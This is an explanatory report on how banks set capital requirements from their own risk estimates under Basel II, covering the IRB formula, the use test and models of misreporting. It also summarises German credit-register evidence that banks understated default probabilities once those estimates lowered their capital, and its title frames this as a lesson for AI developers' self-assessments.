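# Banks' understatement of risk in their own capital models, and what it implies for AI developers' self-assessments

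## How a bank's own risk estimates set its capital requirement

Bank capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses first. Governments set a legal minimum for it. Since 2007 international rules have let large banks estimate the riskiness of their own loans, and those estimates determine the minimum. A bank that reports safer loans needs less capital. Researchers have compared the estimates with later defaults and with other banks' estimates for the same borrowers, and several found them too low, most of all at banks that were short of capital. Other studies suggest the opposite. Companies that develop artificial intelligence also assess the dangers of their own systems. Banks have assessed their own risks under these rules for almost twenty years while standing to lose from bad outcomes, so their record is evidence about whether having something to lose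 makes an assessor honest.

### Why regulators require capital

A bank that has lent out 100 might have raised 92 from depositors and other lenders and 8 from its shareholders. The 8 is its capital, or equity. The bank has lent out this money along with the rest rather than holding it in reserve. If borrowers fail to repay 5, the shareholders' stake shrinks to 3 and the depositors lose nothing. If they fail to repay 10, the shareholders lose everything and the bank owes 2 more than it owns.

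Without regulation, a bank's shareholders would probably choose a thinner capital cushion than the public would want. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, trace the problem to the safety nets around banks: deposit insurance, central bank support and the expectation of a government bailout. These prevent panics, in which depositors all withdraw at once and bring down a sound bank, but they also let risky banks borrow too cheaply. An insured depositor has no reason to demand higher interest when the bank's cushion gets thinner, and neither does a bondholder who expects a rescue. Much of the damage from a bank failure also falls on outsiders, such as firms that lose their source of credit. A capital requirement makes the owners bear more of the loss.

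Owners may find it costly to hold more capital. The Basel Committee wrote in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) that banks have an incentive to minimise capital because holding less frees resources for profitable investments. A bank that earns 1 on loans of 100 makes 12.5% on capital of 8. On capital of 5 it would make 20%, before paying interest on the extra 3 it would have to borrow. Part of that higher return only compensates the owners for higher risk, since any given loss takes a larger share of their stake. But where guarantees keep the bank's borrowing cheap, some of the gain is real and comes at the guarantor's expense.

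### From fixed weights to banks' own estimates

Most countries base their capital rules on the work of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which the central bank governors of the Group of Ten industrial countries set up in 1975. The committee cannot make law, so its members agree on standards and then propose them in their own countries.

*International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), the Basel Committee's first capital accord, now usually called Basel I, gave each class of bank assets a risk weight of 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100%. A bank multiplies the value of each asset by its risk weight and adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets, or RWA. By the end of 1992, international banks had to have capital of at least 8% of RWA. At least half of that had to be core capital, meaning equity and disclosed reserves. The rest could include weaker items,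 such as long-term debt that ranks behind the bank's other debts.

A loan to a private company carried a weight of 100%, so the bank needed 8 of capital for every 100 it lent. A home mortgage carried 50%, because such loans had led to very low losses in most countries, so the bank needed 4. Claims on the governments of rich countries could carry a weight of zero.

The Committee had deliberately kept the scheme simple and acknowledged that it involved some broad-brush judgements. Loans to a company with full order books and to one close to bankruptcy both carried a 100% risk weight. As Behn and colleagues note, critics soon saw that a riskier loan within a class earned more interest but needed no more capital, so a bank could take on more risk without raising its capital requirement.

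The rules first let banks use their own models in 1996, when an amendment extended Basel I to market risk, the danger of losses on tradable assets when interest rates, exchange rates or share prices move. According to the G-24 (2023), a group of developing countries, a bank could use its own risk-management model or follow a standard calculation.

Five years later, the Basel Committee proposed doing something similar for loans. *The Internal Ratings-Based Approach* (2001) gave two aims: "risk sensitivity", meaning that the requirement should follow the actual drivers of loss in a bank's portfolio, and "incentive compatibility", meaning that the framework should encourage banks to keep improving their risk management. Banks would supply inputs for each loan to a formula set by the regulators. Some banks already had statistical models of their entire loan book, including the tendency of borrowers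 to default together, but the Committee decided against letting them use these models to set their requirements because it had concluded that the data were too weak and the outputs too hard to validate.

The Basel Committee kept that division of labour in the final agreement, Basel II, which it issued in June 2004. Banks could start using it at the end of 2006, or at the end of 2007 for the most advanced methods. The Committee's compiled text, *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2006), kept the 8% minimum and described the greater use of banks' internal risk assessments as a significant innovation.

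Basel II let banks choose between two ways of setting the risk weights on their loans. Under the standardised approach, regulators fix the weights. A loan to a company without a rating from an outside agency gets a weight of 100%, much as under Basel I. In some countries nearly every company is unrated; in the German loans that Behn and colleagues studied, only 0.1% of the companies had an outside rating. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, the bank's own estimates determine the weights, provided its supervisor has approved the models behind them. The IRB approach needs expensive systems, and mostly large banks adopted it. Of the 1,603 German banks in the same sample, 45 applied for it, but they accounted for about half of the loans.

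### What the bank estimates

The IRB formula takes four inputs:

- Probability of default (PD), the estimated chance that a borrower fails to pay within the next year.
- Loss given default (LGD), the share of a loan the bank expects to lose if the borrower defaults. Collateral lowers it.
- Exposure at default (EAD), the amount the borrower would owe at that point, including any unused credit line it is likely to have drawn by then.
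- Maturity (M), roughly the remaining life of the loan in years.

The PD describes the borrower, while the other three describe the particular loan. Two banks that lend to the same company on very different terms should therefore estimate similar PDs. A borrower counts as in default when it is more than 90 days late on a material debt or when the bank thinks it unlikely to pay in full.

The IRB approach has two versions. In the foundation version, the bank estimates only the PD, and regulators set the other values. For an ordinary unsecured loan to a company, Basel II set the LGD at 45%, and the standard maturity is 2.5 years. In the advanced version, the bank estimates all four. The Committee offered both versions because, according to its 2001 proposal, many banks, including some of the best, could credibly estimate the chance of default but struggled to estimate the size of the loss.

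### The formula, with an example

Some borrowers default every year, and a bank can forecast the average loss. This expected loss is PD × LGD × EAD. Banks treat it as a cost of doing business and cover it with interest income and provisions (sums set aside against bad loans). Capital is for years in which losses run far above the average. The formula therefore converts a PD for ordinary times into a loss for a very bad year, then subtracts the expected loss, which the bank has already covered.

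For a loan to a company, the capital requirement K, as a share of the exposure, is:

K = [ LGD × N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD × LGD ] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

N is the standard normal distribution function, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, and G is its inverse. R and b both depend on the PD:

R = 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD), to a very close approximation

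b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

For example, a loan of 100 might have a maturity of 2.5 years, a loss given default (LGD) of 45% and a probability of default (PD) of 0.38%, the median in the German data of Behn and colleagues.

The core of the formula comes from the economist Robert Merton's idea that a company defaults when the value of its assets falls below what it owes. If changes in asset value follow a normal distribution, a PD of 0.38% means that the company defaults once its assets do about 2.67 standard deviations worse than average, so G(PD) is about −2.67.

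The formula next estimates the borrower's chance of default in a very bad year. The model assumes that all borrowers are affected by a single common factor, roughly the state of the world economy, and that the rest of each borrower's risk is specific to that borrower. R, the asset correlation, measures how strongly a borrower depends on the common factor. It runs from 24% for the safest companies down to 12% for the riskiest, since riskier companies tend to fail for reasons of their own. (Companies with annual sales below €50 million get a reduction of up to 4 percentage points.) In the example, R is about 22%. The term G(0.999) sets the common factor at a level so bad that a worse one is expected only once in a thousand years. In such a year, the formula gives the borrower an 8.3% chance of default, about 22 times the ordinary figure.

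With an LGD of 45%, the loss in that year is 3.75 per 100 lent. Subtracting the expected loss of 0.17 leaves 3.58. The last factor adjusts for maturity, because a longer loan gives the borrower more time to deteriorate. The adjustment is proportionally larger for good borrowers, whose credit quality has more room to decline. At 2.5 years it multiplies the result by 1.37, which gives a K of 4.89%.

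To get RWA, the bank multiplies K by the exposure and by 12.5, the reciprocal of 8%. Basel II then multiplied RWA under the IRB approach by a scaling factor of 1.06, because the Committee wanted to keep overall capital near its Basel I level while still giving banks a reason to adopt the more advanced methods. The Basel Committee (2006) confirmed the factor in May of that year after reviewing further impact studies. The loan's final risk weight is about 65%, and 8% of that is 5.19 of capital per 100 lent. Under the standardised approach, the same loan to an unrated company would need 8.

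If the bank had instead estimated the PD at 0.49% for the same loan to the same borrower, the chance of default in the bad year would rise to 9.7%, the risk weight to about 73% and the capital requirement to 5.85% of the loan. On €10 billion of such loans, the higher estimate would require about €66 million more capital.

The table gives the results for a wider range of PDs, with the other inputs unchanged.

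| PD | Risk weight | Capital per 100 lent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 31% | 2.51 |
| 0.38% | 65% | 5.19 |
| 0.49% | 73% | 5.85 |
| 1.00% | 98% | 7.83 |
| 2.00% | 122% | 9.74 |
| 5.00% | 159% | 12.71 |

As a borrower's estimated probability of default (PD) rises, the capital requirement climbs quickly at first and then flattens out, because the bad-year step raises low PDs by a larger multiple. A once-in-a-thousand-years recession multiplies a PD of 0.10% by about 34 but a PD of 5% by less than 6. A weak borrower has a fair chance of failing in any year and depends less on the economy.

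A small cut in a low PD reduces a bank's capital requirement much more than the same cut in a high one. Lowering a PD by 0.11 percentage points saves 0.66 of capital per 100 lent if the PD starts at 0.49%, but only about 0.09 if it starts at 5%. The difference is smaller if the bank cuts every PD by the same proportion. A 22% cut lowers the requirement by about 11% at a PD of 0.49% and by about 8% at a PD of 5%.

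The Committee's 2005 note says that it chose the 99.9% confidence level partly to protect against errors in banks' own estimates. But that level is the same for every bank, so a bank that reports lower PDs than another still gets a lower capital requirement.

The formula bases the capital for a loan only on that loan, not on what else the bank owns. The Committee adopted this simplification because anything else would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. As a result, a bank cannot reduce its requirement by holding a well-diversified loan book, and it can easily work out how much capital a lower PD would save on each loan.

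### Approval and validation

An outsider would struggle to tell a probability of default of 0.38% from one of 0.49%, because the difference amounts to about one default a year among 1,000 borrowers. The rules therefore cover how banks produce their estimates as well as how those estimates compare with actual outcomes.

Behn and colleagues describe how this worked in Germany. A bank first submitted a plan giving the date, within five years, by which each of its loan portfolios would move to the IRB approach. It had to show that it had already used each portfolio's model internally for at least three years. Supervisors examined the models one at a time and held back those with too little data or unsatisfactory results. Once they approved a model, every loan in that portfolio moved permanently. With a few exceptions, the bank eventually had to move its remaining portfolios too. The Committee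 had insisted on this in 2001 to stop banks from "cherry-picking", or using their own estimates only where these lowered the requirement.

After a model was approved, the bank had to validate it every year and adjust it if its estimates did not fit actual defaults and losses. This is a lot of work for both banks and regulators, because many banks have more than 100 risk models, with thousands of parameters in total.

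The Basel Committee's current standard, *IRB approach*, has been in force since January 2023 and has much the same structure. The bank must show that it meets the requirements at the start and for as long as it uses the approach. The unit responsible for the rating system must be independent of the staff who make the loans, and internal auditors must review the system at least once a year. A PD must reflect the long-run average of yearly default rates, so that a few good years do not pull it down. The bank must also add a margin of conservatism to its estimates, with the stated purpose of avoiding over-optimism, and the margin must be larger where the data are poor.

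In the euro area, the European Central Bank or a national authority acting for it inspects the models. Beyer and Kund's *Severity over quantity*, a working paper that the central bank published in 2026, explains that a bank usually triggers an inspection itself by asking for approval of a new model or a material change to an old one. Inspectors examine the model at the bank and grade each fault on a four-point scale. The bank then gets a deadline to fix the faults. If serious faults suggest that the model understates risk, the supervisor can also raise the bank's RWA until they are fixed.

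### The use test

All of these checks are weaker because the bank knows more about its borrowers than the supervisor does. Regulators tried to use that knowledge by letting banks measure their own risk. According to Beyer and Kund's summary of the rationale, banks have a better view of the particular risks in their own portfolios, so their measurements should be more accurate and the system more stable. This can work only if banks want their measurements to be accurate.

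A bank does have reasons to want accurate risk estimates. If it underestimates the chance of default, it will charge too little interest and lend to the wrong companies, and its shareholders will bear the losses first. Regulators wanted to tie the figures a bank gives its supervisor to the figures it uses when its own money is at stake, and they did this through the "use test". Under paragraph 444 of Basel II, internal ratings and estimates must play "an essential role" in the bank's credit approval, risk management, internal capital allocation and governance. A rating system that exists only to qualify for the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach is not acceptable.

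*The IRB Use Test* (Basel Committee, 2006) explains why banks must also use their regulatory risk estimates in running the business. If banks used the estimates for regulation alone, they could have an incentive to minimise the capital requirement instead of measuring risk accurately, and little reason to keep the estimates up to date. If loan officers and managers rely on the same estimates, errors hurt the business and someone complains. The Committee hoped this would put "continuous pressure" on the quality of the estimates from inside the bank. It told supervisors to watch for warning signs, including a rating system with artificially low capital requirements that did not match the bank's internal approach to measuring risk.

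The Committee's test allows some differences between the estimates a bank reports to its supervisor and the private estimates it acts on. For instance, a bank pricing a seven-year loan wants the chance of default over seven years, while the capital formula uses the chance over one year. The bank must document such differences and show that they are reasonable. The reported estimates must play an essential role in the bank's decisions, but the Committee wrote that this is not necessarily "an exclusive or primary role". Supervisors have to judge how large a gap is acceptable, largely from documents that the bank provides, and a bank that is short of capital has a motive to let the gap widen.

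## Why exposure to losses may not keep the reported figure honest

The case for trusting banks with their own risk estimates is that a bank's shareholders lose money when it misjudges a borrower, while a regulator who makes the same mistake loses nothing. Self-interest should therefore make the bank's estimate at least as careful as a regulator's. *Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017) accepts that banks have strong incentives to build good models for their own investment decisions.

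But the argument applies only to the private estimate, the figure the bank would act on with its own money. A bank can believe that a borrower's probability of default (PD) is 0.49%, use that figure to decide on the loan and set the interest rate, and report 0.38% to its supervisor. The bank loses money if it lends badly, but the low report doesn't make the borrower more likely to default, so a bank that lends well loses nothing by reporting falsely until somebody finds out.

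### What a lower report is worth

On a loan of €100 million with the same terms as in the earlier example, reporting a PD of 0.38% instead of 0.49% lowers the capital requirement from €5.85 million to €5.19 million, which frees €0.66 million. If equity costs the bank 8 percentage points a year more than debt, replacing that amount of equity with debt saves about €53,000 a year. The 8-point gap is an illustrative assumption, and a 4-point gap would halve this saving and those below.

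Now suppose the bank had to use a single figure for everything, so it also priced the loan at a PD of 0.38%. It would undercharge the borrower for expected losses by 0.11% × 45% of €100 million, or about €50,000 a year. That would cancel nearly all of the saving, and if equity cost only 5 points more than debt, the bank would lose money by understating the PD. The use test relies on this logic, and it works only to the extent that it forces the bank to use one figure. A bank that keeps two figures saves the €53,000 and still charges the right interest.

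The saving also depends on how much capital the bank has. A bank that chooses to hold far more than the minimum gains little when the minimum falls, but a bank right at the minimum can immediately replace equity with debt or lend more. With €5.85 million of capital, it can make €100 million of these loans if it reports honestly and almost €113 million if it reports 0.38%.

### The probability of detection and the size of the penalty

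Let p be the chance that the supervisor detects the false report in a given year, and F the penalty. Honest reporting pays when

p × F ≥ €53,000.

If the supervisor catches one false report in ten each year, the penalty F must be at least €530,000 on this one loan. If it catches one in twenty, F must be at least about €1.06 million. F counts only what the bank loses compared with having been honest from the start, so it is zero if the supervisor just orders the bank to use the correct PD from then on. Extra capital on top of the honest requirement does count as a penalty, but at 8 points a year the bank would have to hold an extra €6.6 million for a year to lose €530,000, and €6.6 million is more than the entire requirement for the loan.

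A supervisor who relies on default records alone is unlikely to catch a bank that understates its borrowers' probability of default (PD). Suppose the bank reports a PD of 0.38% for each of 1,000 borrowers, and the supervisor raises the alarm if eight or more default within a year. If defaults are independent, the alarm goes off in about 12% of years when the true PD is 0.49%, and in about 4% of years when the reported figure is correct. But defaults cluster in recessions, so one year's count is even less informative. Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, calls credit risk models extremely difficult to backtest, because they forecast a year ahead and the data are scarce.

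Supervisors can raise p by auditing. *Auditing and Bank Capital Regulation* (Prescott, 2004) concludes that they should audit the banks that look safest most often. Those banks hold the least capital, so a risky bank that wants to save capital will pretend to be one of them. In the example, suppose that an audit always reveals the truth and that the penalty is fixed at €1 million. To stop a bank with a true PD of 0.49% from reporting 0.38%, the supervisor must audit about 5% of such reports. Reporting 0.10% would save the same bank €3.34 million of capital, which is worth about €267,000 a year, so the supervisor must audit about 27% of those reports. Reports of high risk hardly need auditing, since no bank gains by exaggerating its risk.

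Regulators could instead vary the penalty with the report. In the model of Sizova (2022), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, a bank makes an investment that fails with probability ω, which only the bank knows. It reports a risk r, holds capital K(r) and, if the investment fails, pays a penalty T(r). If the bank is indifferent to risk as such, its payoff is

1 − K(r) − ωT(r).

A lower report reduces K but increases the penalty after a failure. The bank does best by reporting the truth only if these two effects balance at r = ω, so that K′(ω) = −ωT′(ω). The capital saved by a slightly lower report must equal the extra penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it, so the penalty has to be very large when failure is rare. If the supervisor could fine the bank only when the borrower in the example defaulted, which happens about once in 200 years, the fine after a low report would have to exceed the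 fine after an honest one by about €10.8 million. A smaller penalty is enough to deter banks that dislike risk. Sizova's own data come from trading models, where she found the actual penalties too weak to prevent misreporting.

### When the bank cannot pay the penalty

Colliard's model shows what penalties can achieve and where they fail. In it, a bank knows which of several risk models correctly describes its loans. It can report a more optimistic one, but then it has to persuade the supervisor and may make some bad decisions. The report determines the capital requirement, which determines how much the bank can lend.

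Invented figures can illustrate Colliard's scheme. Suppose a safe bank has low losses in 95% of years and a risky bank in 80%. Under the standardised approach, the safe bank would earn 100 and the risky bank 90. The regulator sets its charges so that a bank reporting the optimistic model keeps 105.3 if losses are low and nothing if they are high, while a bank reporting the cautious model keeps 90 either way. The safe bank can expect 95% of 105.3, or 100, from reporting the optimistic model. The risky bank would expect only 84 from the same report, so it reports the cautious model. Every bank reports honestly, even if lying itself costs nothing, and no bank earns more on average than it would have under the standardised approach.

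The scheme works only if the two models make clearly different predictions. If the risky bank had low losses in 94% of years, it would expect 99 from the optimistic report and would lie. The problem is worse when the models agree about ordinary years and differ only about disasters, for which there is the least data to settle which model is right. A bank that reports the optimistic model holds little capital, so losses large enough to expose the report also bankrupt the bank, and the regulator can no longer fine it.

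Colliard found three ways to get banks to report honestly, none of them attractive. The regulator can reward caution by promising to rescue failing banks only if they had reported high risk. It can demand so much capital that even a bank that reported low risk survives long enough to pay a fine. Or it can let banks that report high risk keep extra profit, in effect paying them to be honest. If the regulator cannot use penalties at all, it has to make the capital requirement depend less on the reported risk, which gives up some of the risk sensitivity that was its reason for allowing internal models.

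Bankruptcy is also valuable to the owners in itself, because limited liability means they can lose no more than they put in. Creditors or the deposit insurer bear the remaining losses. Economists compare this protection to a put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price even if its value has fallen, because the owners can in effect hand over the bank's assets to settle its debts. *Ratings-Based Regulation and Systematic Risk Incentives* (Iannotta, Pennacchi and Santos, 2018) follows Robert Merton in valuing deposit insurance as such an option. A fair insurance premium would equal the option's value, but actual premiums hardly vary with risk. The owners therefore gain from thinner capital and riskier assets, at the insurer's expense. This gain could account for part of the 8-point gap between the costs of equity and debt in the example.

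Colliard argues that even if uninsured lenders recognize that a bank's model is optimistic and demand more interest, they and the bank together still ignore the losses they pass on to the insurer. A bank's charter value, meaning the future profits it would forfeit by failing, weakens the incentive to understate risk, because a bank with high charter value has much to lose even if it has little capital. In the model of Iannotta and colleagues, the banks that hold as little capital as they can are those with low charter value.

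Those banks need not report anything false. A credit rating or PD measures how likely a borrower is to default, and the capital requirement follows from it. Two loans with the same rating can still differ in how likely they are to go bad in a recession, when most other loans go bad too. Lenders earn more interest on the loan that is more sensitive to the economy, but the rating-based rules require no more capital for it. Iannotta and colleagues studied 165 American banks' investments in syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. Among loans with the same rating, banks with less capital tended to choose those with higher interest and more of this recession risk, which they could do even if all their PDs were accurate.

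### The dispute over the leverage ratio

A leverage ratio requires a bank to hold a minimum amount of capital against its total assets, whatever their estimated risk. Blum (2008), in *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction*, argued that such a minimum can make banks report their risks more honestly, even though it doesn't depend on what they report. He found that risk-based requirements may not be enough to ensure honest reporting when supervisors have limited ability to identify or punish dishonest banks.

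Suppose a bank reports a PD of 0.10% for all its loans and therefore holds 2.51 of capital per 100 lent. A loss of 3 makes it insolvent, so the owners escape part of the loss and the supervisor cannot collect a fine. With a leverage ratio of 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the bank would still have 2 left after the same loss. This example shows both of Blum's mechanisms. The owners' option to walk away is worth less because they would first have to lose more of their own money, and the bank keeps some net worth that a supervisor who discovers the false report can take away. The ratio also limits how much a bank can reduce its capital by underreporting risk. A bank whose true PD is 0.49% could hold 3.34 less capital per 100 lent by reporting 0.10% without the leverage ratio, but only 0.85 less with it.

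Mariathasan and Merrouche, who have studied how banks' risk weights change under internal models, use Blum's argument to support the leverage ratio in Basel III, the reforms that followed the financial crisis. They also suggest that regulators might estimate the models' inputs themselves, which would be costly but end the conflict of interest.

Colliard disagrees about the leverage ratio. Blum's model has two types of bank and two sizes of loss, and Colliard argues that a floor is equivalent to making requirements less sensitive to reports only when there are two types. With many types, a floor restrains the safest banks, which had no need to lie, but the requirement still rises just as steeply with reported risk for the riskier banks above it. The floor also affects the loan market. Safe banks that hit the floor lend less, so interest rates on loans rise. Extra lending then becomes more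 profitable for riskier banks above the floor, so they report lower risks to make room for it. If there is only one bank in Colliard's model, this market effect disappears and the floor always reduces misreporting.

Banks may also understate risk by honest mistake. *Leverage ratio requirement, credit allocation and bank stability* (Kiema and Jokivuolle, 2011) found that banks specialising in low-risk loans could adapt to a 3% leverage ratio requirement by making high-risk loans as well. If the models of low-risk loans were badly wrong, as in the American subprime mortgage crisis, the requirement might even make banks less stable.

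None of these results settles whether a leverage ratio works in practice. Either way, Blum's second mechanism matters for self-assessment, because a penalty deters a bank only if the bank would still have the money to pay it. The penalty also requires a supervisor willing to impose it. The published version of *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* adds that a national supervisor may prefer different capital ratios from those set by international authorities, in which case its best course is to tolerate biased models.

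### Keeping a second model from the regulator

If banks keep better estimates to themselves, supervisors could try to find them. Leitner and Yilmaz asked whether a regulator that could inspect every model for free should do so, and found that sometimes it should not. In their example, a bank owes 1 and has 1 in cash plus some other assets. It can invest the cash in a project that pays 2 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The project's chance of success depends on which of four equally likely states of the world is true.

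| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the project succeeds | 10% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Value of the bank's other assets | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Total gain from investing | −0.80 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Gain to the bank's owners | −0.17 | 0.22 | −0.08 | 0.60 |

The owners' gain differs from the total gain because creditors bear part of the loss if the project fails. In state 2 the project fails 60% of the time, and the creditors then recover 0.3 of the 1 they are owed. Their expected loss is 0.42, which turns a total loss of 0.20 into a gain of 0.22 for the owners. So the owners want the bank to invest in states 2 and 4, while the regulator wants it to invest only in state 4.

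The bank can build a precise model, which identifies the state, or a coarse one, which reveals only whether it is state 1. If the regulator sees everything and the bank builds the precise model, the regulator allows the project only in state 4, and the owners expect to gain 0.15. When the coarse model rules out state 1, the regulator knows only that the state is 2, 3 or 4. The project is worth having on average across those three, so the regulator allows it, and the owners expect to gain 0.185 with this model. They therefore build only the coarse model, and the bank wastes money in state 3 because it cannot distinguish that state from 2 and 4.

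The regulator does better by agreeing not to inspect the precise model. The bank then builds both models and shows the regulator only the coarse one. It gets permission in the same three states and privately uses the precise model to avoid state 3. The owners now expect 0.205, and the total gain doubles from 0.05 to 0.10.

If the bank instead owes only 0.8, its owners have less to gain from passing losses to creditors, and they build the precise model even though the regulator will see it. The bank invests only in state 4, and the total gain is 0.15. In this example, full monitoring works well when the bank has less debt but backfires when it has more. This pattern does not always hold in the general model, where for some values the regulator should monitor banks with high or low debt closely and those in between less closely.

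In the example, the coarse model gives the correct average chance of success across states 2, 3 and 4, so comparing it with later outcomes would reveal no error. The bank has said nothing false, but it knows more than it has shown. A regulator who checks only whether reported estimates are right on average would miss this concealment.

### Two meanings of weak capital

Many of these arguments imply that banks short of capital will understate risk the most, but for two reasons. One is that a bank near its legal minimum gains more from a lower requirement. The other is that a bank whose owners have little money at stake passes more of its losses to others and has less to pay a penalty with. Making owners bear more of the losses should improve reports if the second reason explains the understatement, but may do little if the first does.

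Banks whose owners have little at stake are often also close to the regulatory minimum, but the two conditions are distinct. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, risk-weighted assets of 30 and capital of 3. Its capital is 10% of risk-weighted assets, above an 8% minimum, but its owners stand to lose only 3 for every 100 of assets. A second bank has the same assets, risk-weighted assets of 95 and capital of 7.7. Its capital is 8.1% of risk-weighted assets, barely above the minimum, but its owners have more than twice as much at stake. In this report, "weakly capitalised" means close to the regulatory minimum, like the second bank.

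Understatement also hides the first kind of weakness. A bank that understates its PDs has lower risk-weighted assets and so appears further above the minimum than it is. Researchers therefore need to measure a bank's capital position before it starts using its own estimates.

*Bank Capital and Risk-Taking*, a Bank of England paper, suggests another way to tell the two explanations apart. In its model, a bank facing immediate closure gambles because it cares only about survival, while a bank moderately short of capital becomes cautious because it wants to protect its future profits. The cautious bank might still want relief from its capital requirement, and so lend prudently while reporting low PDs. The table lists this comparison and three others that could separate the explanations if other conditions stayed the same.

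| Comparison | If the value of a lower requirement drives understatement | If the owners' small stake drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Banks equally close to the minimum, with different capital relative to total assets | They understate by similar amounts | Those with less capital relative to assets understate more |
| A regulator raises a bank's minimum, and the bank later raises capital | Understatement grows when the minimum rises | It shrinks once the owners have more at stake |
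| A new law makes owners or managers liable for more of the losses | Little change | Understatement shrinks |
| Banks moderately short of capital and banks close to closure | Both understate | Mainly those close to closure understate |

The tests separate the two explanations less clearly in data than in theory. In Colliard's model, for instance, low capital encourages misreporting because of limited liability, so the explanations partly overlap. A bank near closure also most urgently needs a lower capital requirement.

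Researchers have to rule out honest error before choosing between the two. Colliard's model predicts more understatement when demand for loans is high, when supervision is weak, where the capital formula responds most steeply to the risk estimate, and among banks just above a newly imposed floor. An honest modelling mistake should not depend on any of these, though loan demand seems the weakest test, since a boom also leaves few recent defaults in the data and could make an honest model too optimistic. The steepness of the formula is a stronger test because the borrower's actual risk does not depend on it. Interest rates can also help, since a bank that charges for more risk than it reports probably has a higher private estimate.

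Personal liability appears to have made nineteenth-century American bankers more careful with risk. When a national bank failed, a shareholder could owe creditors an extra sum of up to the face value of the shares, so a banker who owned shares in his own bank could lose household wealth. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) examines New England banks between 1867 and 1880, after new marital property laws had protected wives' property from their husbands' creditors. The protection depended on the date of the marriage, so some bankers had more to lose than others. Banks whose managers had married after the laws changed borrowed more relative to their capital and were more likely to keep bad loans going. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. The study does not show whether liability would also have made bankers report their risk estimates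 honestly, because these banks did not set their own capital requirements by estimating the riskiness of their loans.

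## German loan records before and after the change of rules

Germany's move to Basel II allowed researchers to test whether banks understate risk when their capital requirements depend on their estimates. For several years, the same banks reported some estimates that affected their capital requirements and others that did not. Behn and colleagues compared the two in a study published in the Journal of Finance in 2022, using the credit register of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank.

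### One firm, two kinds of loan

The register covers exposures of at least €1.5 million and combines everything a bank has lent to one firm into a single entry, counted here as one loan. From 2008 banks also had to report each loan's probability of default (PD), risk weight, collateral and losses, and whether it fell under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach or the standardised approach. Behn and colleagues used the fourth-quarter entries from 2008 to 2012 and dropped loans already in default. For the 45 banks that adopted the IRB approach, this left 237,985 yearly observations of IRB loans and 59,000 of loans still under the standardised approach.

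These banks moved their portfolios one at a time, as supervisors approved the models. Before a portfolio moved, the bank already reported probabilities of default (PDs) for its loans, because supervisors needed them to judge the model, but fixed weights determined the capital. Once the portfolio moved, the PDs determined the capital. The order depended partly on the quality of the models and partly on when banks submitted them, because supervisors did not have the staff to examine every model at once and took them roughly first come, first served.

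A manufacturer might therefore borrow from two of these banks, one that had transferred its portfolio and one that was still waiting to do so. Both banks had to estimate the firm's probability of default (PD) within a year. German loan contracts usually contain cross-default clauses, under which a firm that defaults on one loan defaults on all of them, so different loan terms do not justify different PDs.

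Behn and colleagues estimated an equation of this form:

log(PD) = firm-and-year effect + bank-and-year effect + δ × IRB + loan characteristics + error

IRB is 1 if the bank produced the PD under the IRB approach and 0 otherwise. The firm-and-year effect removes whatever made the firm risky in that year, including a recession. The bank-and-year effect removes a bank's general optimism or pessimism about its borrowers. The coefficient δ is the remaining difference associated with the change of rules. A loan counts as IRB only if the bank lent the firm substantially more after the transfer, because a PD set before the transfer would reflect the old incentives.

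A bank that wanted approval had a reason to make its PDs on waiting loans look sound, perhaps even cautious. Such caution would widen the gap in PDs between the two kinds of loan, so the estimates also need checking against actual defaults.

### Estimates, defaults and losses

The table gives the average PD and the share of loans that defaulted within the following year.

| Year | Standardised loans: PD | Standardised loans: defaults | IRB loans: PD | IRB loans: defaults |
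|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2.65% | 2.57% | 1.53% | 3.05% |
| 2009 | 2.92% | 2.48% | 1.93% | 2.89% |
| 2010 | 2.64% | 1.73% | 1.99% | 2.30% |
| 2011 | 2.39% | 1.88% | 1.74% | 2.51% |
| 2012 | 2.37% | 1.93% | 1.60% | 2.13% |

For standardised loans, the banks' estimates of default probability were about right in 2008 and too high afterwards, as one would expect in a recovery. For IRB loans, the same banks' estimates were too low every year. The banks had assigned lower default probabilities to IRB loans than to standardised loans, but the IRB loans defaulted more often, although the difference was small and by 2012 no longer statistically significant.

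The IRB models were somewhat better than the models still awaiting approval at telling which borrowers would default, but their estimates of default risk were too low overall. A supervisor who checked only how the models ranked borrowers would have found nothing wrong.

IRB loans had an average risk weight of 49%. Standardised loans averaged 61.6%, and would have averaged 59% under the IRB formula, using the default probabilities their banks reported. Yet losses on the IRB loans were at least as high. Banks initially wrote off about 0.5% of the loan amount in both groups. Final losses take years to emerge, and once Behn and colleagues included the banks' later corrections to whole portfolios, losses on IRB portfolios were 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points higher. In 2013 the European Central Bank (ECB) reviewed the books of 25 German banks and made them set aside about €3 billion more against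 corporate loans. The increases tended to be larger at banks with more IRB loans (correlation 0.33).

### The same borrower in the same year

About a sixth of the observations, 50,798, involve firms that had at least one IRB loan and one standardised loan. For the same firm in the same year, PDs on IRB loans were 29% lower than on standardised loans. Including the bank-and-year effect reduced the gap to 22%, so some of the difference probably came from banks that were optimistic about all their borrowers.

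The earlier example of the capital formula applied the 22% gap to the median loan, which raised its PD from the reported 0.38% to 0.49%. With a 29% gap, the correct PD would be 0.54% and required capital would be 6.09 per 100 lent, compared with 5.19 at the reported PD.

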